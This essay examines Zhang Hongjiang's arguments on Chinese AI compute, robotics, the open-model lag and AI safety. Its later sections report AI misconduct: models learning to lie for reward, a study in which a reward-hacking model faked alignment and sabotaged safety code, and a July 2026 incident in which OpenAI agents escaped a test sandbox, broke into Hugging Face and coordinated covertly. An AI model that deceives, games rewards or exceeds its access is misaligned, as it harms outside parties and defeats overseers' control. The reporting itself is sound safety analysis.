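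Total compute is the compute per answer multiplied by the number of answers. If compute per answer falls tenfold and people respond by asking for thirty times as many answers, total compute triples. If they ask for only five times as many, it halves. So Zhang's claim holds only if use grows by a larger factor than compute per answer falls. Economists call such an increase in total use the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

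The condition may not hold. People who get cheaper light bulbs don't usually light their houses ten times as brightly. AI is more likely to meet the condition, because a lower price makes new uses worth paying for, such as an agent that works through hundreds of steps to finish one job.

ECNS's *DeepSeek algorithms drive AI industry innovation* (2025) describes the first evidence, a report by Inspur and the market-research company International Data Corporation (IDC). The report concluded that DeepSeek's efficiency had not reduced demand for compute, but it came out only a month after DeepSeek's model, and Inspur has an interest in that conclusion because it sells servers. In September 2026, the same two companies reported that agents were causing a surge in token use and raising China's computing power to new highs, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing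 power* (2026).

Tencent's experience is more convincing, because Tencent has to buy the chips. Tang Daosheng (汤道生), who runs its cloud business, told China Securities Journal that token use had grown explosively and that a shortage of compute was still holding it back. So use had not levelled off as answers became cheaper. But models also became more capable in the same period, and some of the new demand would have come even at the old prices. Zhang was right that demand would rise, but it is unclear how much of the rise is due to lower costs.

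### Single breakthroughs and whole systems

In December 2025 Zhang said that Chinese teams were excellent at individual innovations, but that the next stage of AI needed integrated systems of chips, computing clusters and power supply, which are harder to copy. A rival can read about a more efficient way to train a model and try it within weeks, but can't reproduce a large cluster that quickly. A cluster needs a factory to make the chips, a network that keeps tens of thousands of them working in step, cooling, and a connection to the grid. A weakness in any of these leaves the rest partly idle.

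Zhang's example was Elon Musk's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, later expanded to 200,000. zhangxinyue also reports that he equated 500,000 GPUs with 1 megawatt of power. He probably meant 1 gigawatt, since a megawatt would give each GPU only 2 watts. A gigawatt would give each one 2,000 watts, which is plausible once cooling and networking are included.

Chinese companies have since built systems of this size. In July 2026 Sugon showed the Dawning 8000, the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips, at a conference in Shanghai. Almost every major computing vendor there had a "supernode", a group of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that in the same month Z.ai, which develops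 the GLM models, completed a data centre of about 1 gigawatt that uses only Chinese chips.

These projects partly answer Zhang's criticism, since Chinese companies can evidently put chips, networks and power together. But chip counts and power draw measure only the projects' size. Slower chips do less computing with the same electricity, so a gigawatt in China may support much less computing than one in the United States.

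### Business software and robots

Zhang told the 2024 panel that he had envied the foreign market for business software ever since he returned to China 25 years earlier. He said that companies buy such software to become more efficient, but many Chinese companies still relied on manpower. He would therefore advise a Chinese maker of business software to go abroad, where customers were more willing to pay.

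For the same reason, he expected large models to take longer to change software in China. Chinese business-software companies had much smaller revenues than American ones, he said in the December 2024 speech that TMTPost covered. The weak market probably also leaves Chinese model developers with less income to spend on chips.

The investor Zhu Xiaohu made a similar but more optimistic comparison in September 2025. According to TMTPost's *AI Agents Could Replace Apps Entirely, Says Ant Group CEO* (2025), he said that most of the fastest-growing companies that sell to businesses were American, while China was poised for explosive growth in AI applications for consumers. His optimism about consumer applications is close to the attitude Zhang had warned against.

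In robotics, Zhang thinks China has too many companies rather than too few customers. In December 2025 he said the most significant robotics bubble was in China, which had hundreds of robotics companies, each claiming to be strong in both hardware and software, while the United States had a handful. But he also said Chinese manufacturers could finish a hardware upgrade in a week, compared with two months in America. He didn't say what counted as an upgrade, so the exact ratio means little.

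The two claims are consistent. If hardware is quick and cheap to build, hundreds of companies can produce a robot that walks. Zhang said most of these robots were still effectively remote-controlled, and he put general-purpose ones five to ten years away, so investors were paying for an ability that none of the companies had.

Others had noticed this before him. In April 2025 China Securities Journal interviewed investors who had backed humanoid robots and others who had stayed out, and neither group denied that there was a bubble. One of the backers thought a moderate bubble was good for innovation. Companies working on AI for robots had raised about 6 billion yuan in the first three months of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2023.

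The market for robot hands has the same pattern. IDC expects Chinese manufacturers to ship more than 85% of the world's dexterous hands in 2026, not counting those they put into their own robots. But the total is only about 25,000. Most are for humanoid robots, research, teaching and data collection, while industrial use is still exploratory.

### Three months behind

At the 2024 panel Li Hang said that Chinese companies knew the science behind large models but had not mastered the engineering needed to match GPT-4 or Sora. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, only because 29 more days had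 passed. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October on another index by the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and Willison notes that no open model had come so close to the frontier before.

Chinese models have also found users. *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that they handled more tokens than American models for five consecutive weeks up to 7 April on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The analysts attribute much of the Chinese models' appeal to prices close to cost.

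Other measurements are less favorable. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. A discussion under the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, about five months behind one group of comparable closed models and eight to nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5-Pro. American companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

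Even nine months is much better than Zhang's warning implied. But the Chinese laboratories achieved this by building large general models, as he had urged, rather than by relying on applications. At the same panel, he had recommended an interview with Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, on the scaling law.

A new US rule is now putting his later warning about compute to a harder test. Some Chinese developers have been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The export-control agency BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)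 gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 1% of the cluster that Zhang had cited as an example to follow. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. On Raschka's measure, the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. If Moonshot were the only developer and each new model started 64 days behind, the lag just before the next release would be about eight months on a six-month cycle and about fourteen months on a yearly one. Other Chinese companies will release models in between, so the real lag should be shorter. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are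 under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates a lag of up to nine months.

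## Why does he think fast progress makes safety work urgent?

Zhang wants China to have more computing power for AI, but he also thinks AI could lead to human extinction. He argues that AI's general abilities are improving quickly and that a capable system can do great harm even if nobody intends it. He thinks developers spend too little on preventing such harm, and he doesn't expect competing companies and states to hold back voluntarily.

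On 24 March 2024, at the China Development Forum, a state-run conference in Beijing, Zhang gave his fullest argument that fast progress makes safety work urgent. He described human learning as a gently sloping line and machine learning as an exponential curve. Once the curve crosses the line, he said, people can no longer keep up, and machines take even the new jobs that automation creates. He credited part of this reasoning to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who points out that digital systems can pass what they have learned directly to other systems. Zhang was more afraid of a system that could improve itself than of unemployment.

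In the same talk he proposed a "new Moore's law", named after the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By his figures, models advance a generation every one to two years, training costs fall to a quarter every 18 months, and the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $6 million three years later. Zhang used these figures to predict rapid adoption, but they also imply that many more developers will soon be able to afford models with dangerous abilities.

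Fast progress is dangerous only if safety work can't keep up. If thorough testing of a model took nine months, testers could keep up with a new generation every two years, but they would fall further behind with each release if one arrived every six months. Zhang's two curves don't account for the possibility that AI will also speed up testing and defence.

### From Stuart Russell to the red lines

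Zhang was worried about this at least nine months before ChatGPT came out. By February 2022 he had endorsed, as BAAI's chairman, the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping AI under human control. He had also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference. Russell's central argument is that a machine can do harm by achieving an objective that people specified badly, which is much the same as Zhang's point about harm without malice.

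BAAI's conference in June 2023 included a forum on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want). Longport (2023) lists Zhang among the participants. Hinton gave the closing speech. Synced reports that he said his greatest concern was that superintelligent systems would become extremely good at deceiving people. Zhang has since made deception his main theme.

On 10 and 11 March 2024 BAAI helped host an international meeting on AI safety in Beijing. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names Zhang, Huang Tiejun, Hinton and Xue Lan among the participants. They proposed "red lines" that AI development should not cross. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) mentions AI that improves or copies itself and AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction. Another red line concerns systems that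 consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the others. The scientists had no power to enforce these limits. Two weeks later Zhang told the China Development Forum that the world also needed better governance and more safety technology to keep AI within them.

### Ten or fifteen percent

At the Beijing panel that month, Zhang asked whether the AI field should put 10% or 15% of its research spending into safety, since the technology might lead to human extinction. Those figures were lower than the minimum of one third that scientists had asked of leading developers in October 2023, at the first meeting in the red-lines series.

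If a company spends $100 million on research, including $5 million on safety, raising the safety share to 15% would triple the safety budget and cut the rest by only about a tenth. If the company also doubled its total budget, its spending on everything else would still grow from $95 million to $170 million. Zhang's proposal would therefore pay for much more safety research without necessarily slowing capability research. Its effect also depends on what counts as safety, since a company could reach 15% by including work on making its chatbot more polite.

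Zhang also proposed at the panel that any AI model should have to pass a safety certification before release, according to Bit Wise. He supported open-source models partly because outsiders can examine them more easily. But a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so for these models certification has to come before release. Certification before release wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and one of those caused the July 2026 incident that Zhang now cites most prominently.

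### How a reward can teach a model to lie

The headline of the Financial Times' June 2024 interview, *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI*, quotes him as saying that AI systems should never be able to deceive humans. Taken literally, this is probably impossible, because a model that understands people well enough to explain things to them can also work out which falsehoods they would believe. Developers can more realistically aim for a model that doesn't deceive people, and for monitoring that catches it if it does.

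According to zhangxinyue, Zhang said in December 2025 that models may develop lying behaviours as they learn to optimise for rewards. He called keeping AI trustworthy a critical technical challenge.

Suppose a model has failed at a task and must report the result. The grader gives 1 point for reporting success and nothing for admitting failure, but it catches one lie in ten and scores each of those −2. On average, lying earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points and honesty earns zero, so training makes the model more likely to lie. To reverse this, the grader would have to catch more than a third of the lies, which gets harder as the tasks get harder. The penalties also favour lies that the grader can't recognise.

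Yann LeCun was more optimistic at BAAI's 2023 conference. He argued that people could control future AI systems by designing their cost functions, the formulas that score outcomes, to make the systems helpful and give them no desire to dominate. In the example, though, the grader wanted honest reports but failed to write a score that favoured them. One remedy is to give 0.75 points for an honest admission of failure, which is more than the 0.7 for lying. But if the grader gives too many points for admitting failure, the model may learn not to try.

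Anthropic tested what happens when a model learns to cheat for reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways it had not been trained to. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning in about half of its answers included plans to look well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

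This supports Zhang's warning, but the researchers had chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on and had told the model how to cheat. They also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Optimising for rewards can therefore teach deception, but whether it does depends a lot on how developers set up the training.

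### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to Hugging Face to find the answers.

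Zhang called this a very important event in his interview with Yicai Global that September. He was less concerned about the amount of harm than about the fact that nobody had built the model with malicious intent. He was even more concerned that it could design its own behaviour "without realizing the risks involved".

Zhang was right about malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cheating on the test as a primary driver of the incident. But the models sometimes recognised the risks. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, then put the goal first. I don't find that reassuring, and presumably Zhang wouldn't either, because teaching models about risks is not enough if they then give those risks too little weight.

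As in the example of the dishonest report, the agents kept looking for a way to score when honest work failed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

OpenAI had asked the models to find security flaws, so we can't infer from the incident how often a released product would do the same. But OpenAI found that the cheating had begun before the test, in an earlier training run. Agents increasingly tried elaborate ways to cheat, and the training then reinforced this. One agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

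The timing supports Zhang's argument about speed. Some OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, about a week after the agents got into Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the intrusion using its own AI agents, so AI also sped up the defence.

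OpenAI then delayed some of its most advanced training runs and accepted slower research while it fixed the weaknesses. It also said it would slow the development of capabilities when safety required it. Companies can evidently restrain themselves to some extent, although OpenAI did so only after an incident and can change its mind.

### Nuclear plants and nuclear tests

Zhang based his 2024 funding proposal on a comparison with nuclear power. He had heard at a closed-door meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. The figure surprised him, but he believed it. He named neither the speaker nor the data behind it. In September 2026 he made the weaker, more plausible claim that most research funding for nuclear plants now goes to safety.

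Even an accurate figure would depend on how people classify the work. A stronger reactor vessel makes a plant safer, but it may also make the plant last longer. Nuclear power is also a mature technology. Engineers have known how to get electricity from a reactor since the 1950s, so much of the remaining research naturally concerns safety, while AI developers are still working out how to make their systems more capable. The comparison shows that an industry can make safety central to its engineering, but it doesn't establish whether AI's share should be 15% or 50%.

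Zhang also cited Chernobyl as the kind of disaster that safety research should prevent. The reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply, after operators had disabled some of its safety systems. OpenAI's models escaped during a test that also had reduced safeguards. If developers do more testing, as Zhang wants, they will also have to spend more on containing the tests.

He gave two reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. A model is software, so it doesn't leave the kind of physical traces that let satellites and seismic monitors detect nuclear facilities and weapons tests. Also, companies all over the world develop AI and put commercial success first, while a limited number of national institutions carry out most nuclear testing.

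The point about software is strongest for finished models, which people can copy without anyone noticing. Training a leading model is easier to detect because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. A data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide, although satellite images can't show whether it is training a dangerous model or serving a chatbot. Zhang's point about companies is stronger, because even if governments agreed on limits, they would still have to enforce them on businesses that lose customers by falling behind.

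### Calling for compute and caution

Zhang's call for more safety work is in tension with his investments in technology companies and his desire for China to build larger computing systems, which would make its models more capable. In December 2025 he also said that technological progress can only be delayed, not halted. Nine months later he asked the industry to put more energy and resources into testing models for reliability and security "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities".

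Zhang's remark about delay was about truck drivers losing their jobs, not about AI safety. If it applies to AI in general, it strengthens the case for safety work, because people who can't stop a technology can still affect how safe it is when it arrives. A delay would also be useful if researchers spent the time on testing.

Wanting more compute is also compatible with wanting more safety, because testing and monitoring need compute. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more compute into monitoring its models' reasoning. Zhang's investments don't make his warnings insincere either. Strict testing would raise costs for companies like those he invests in, although certification could help large companies by keeping out smaller rivals that can't afford it.

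This defence works for his 2024 proposal, under which capability research could keep growing while safety got a larger share. It works less well for his 2026 position, which puts testing ahead of new capabilities. Zhang has not said how much of any additional compute a Chinese laboratory should use for testing, or whether it should train a stronger model before it can test the one it has. More compute for China could also intensify the competition that he says prevents restraint.

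He has asked for certification, international coordination and supervision, and a shift in effort. He did not call for a pause at either of the March 2024 events, in the reported conversation of December 2025 or in the Yicai interview.

### If a rival catches up

Zhang accepts that if one country pauses, another may catch up. But he told Yicai that "zero-sum" thinking is still wrong for AI because AI affects society so widely. He said national interests must give way when humanity's survival is at risk.

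Whether this answer persuades a government depends on how large the government thinks the risk is. Suppose a country would gain 10 points from winning the race and lose 100 in a global catastrophe. If racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 5 points and racing looks worthwhile. If it raises the chance by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 20 points and the country is better off holding back. Zhang has given no estimate of the risk, so his answer will mostly convince people who already think it is high.

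Even a worried government may race if it expects its rival to, because holding back alone would remove only part of the danger. It needs some assurance that its rival is holding back too. Zhang wants cross-border supervision for this reason, but he has also explained why software is hard to supervise, and he hasn't proposed a way to do it.

Scientists have kept working on narrower agreements. The fifth meeting in the series that produced the red lines took place in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the participants warned that non-state groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They called on countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. China and the United States would both be targets whichever had the better models, so they have a reason to cooperate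 on these threats even if neither will slow down.
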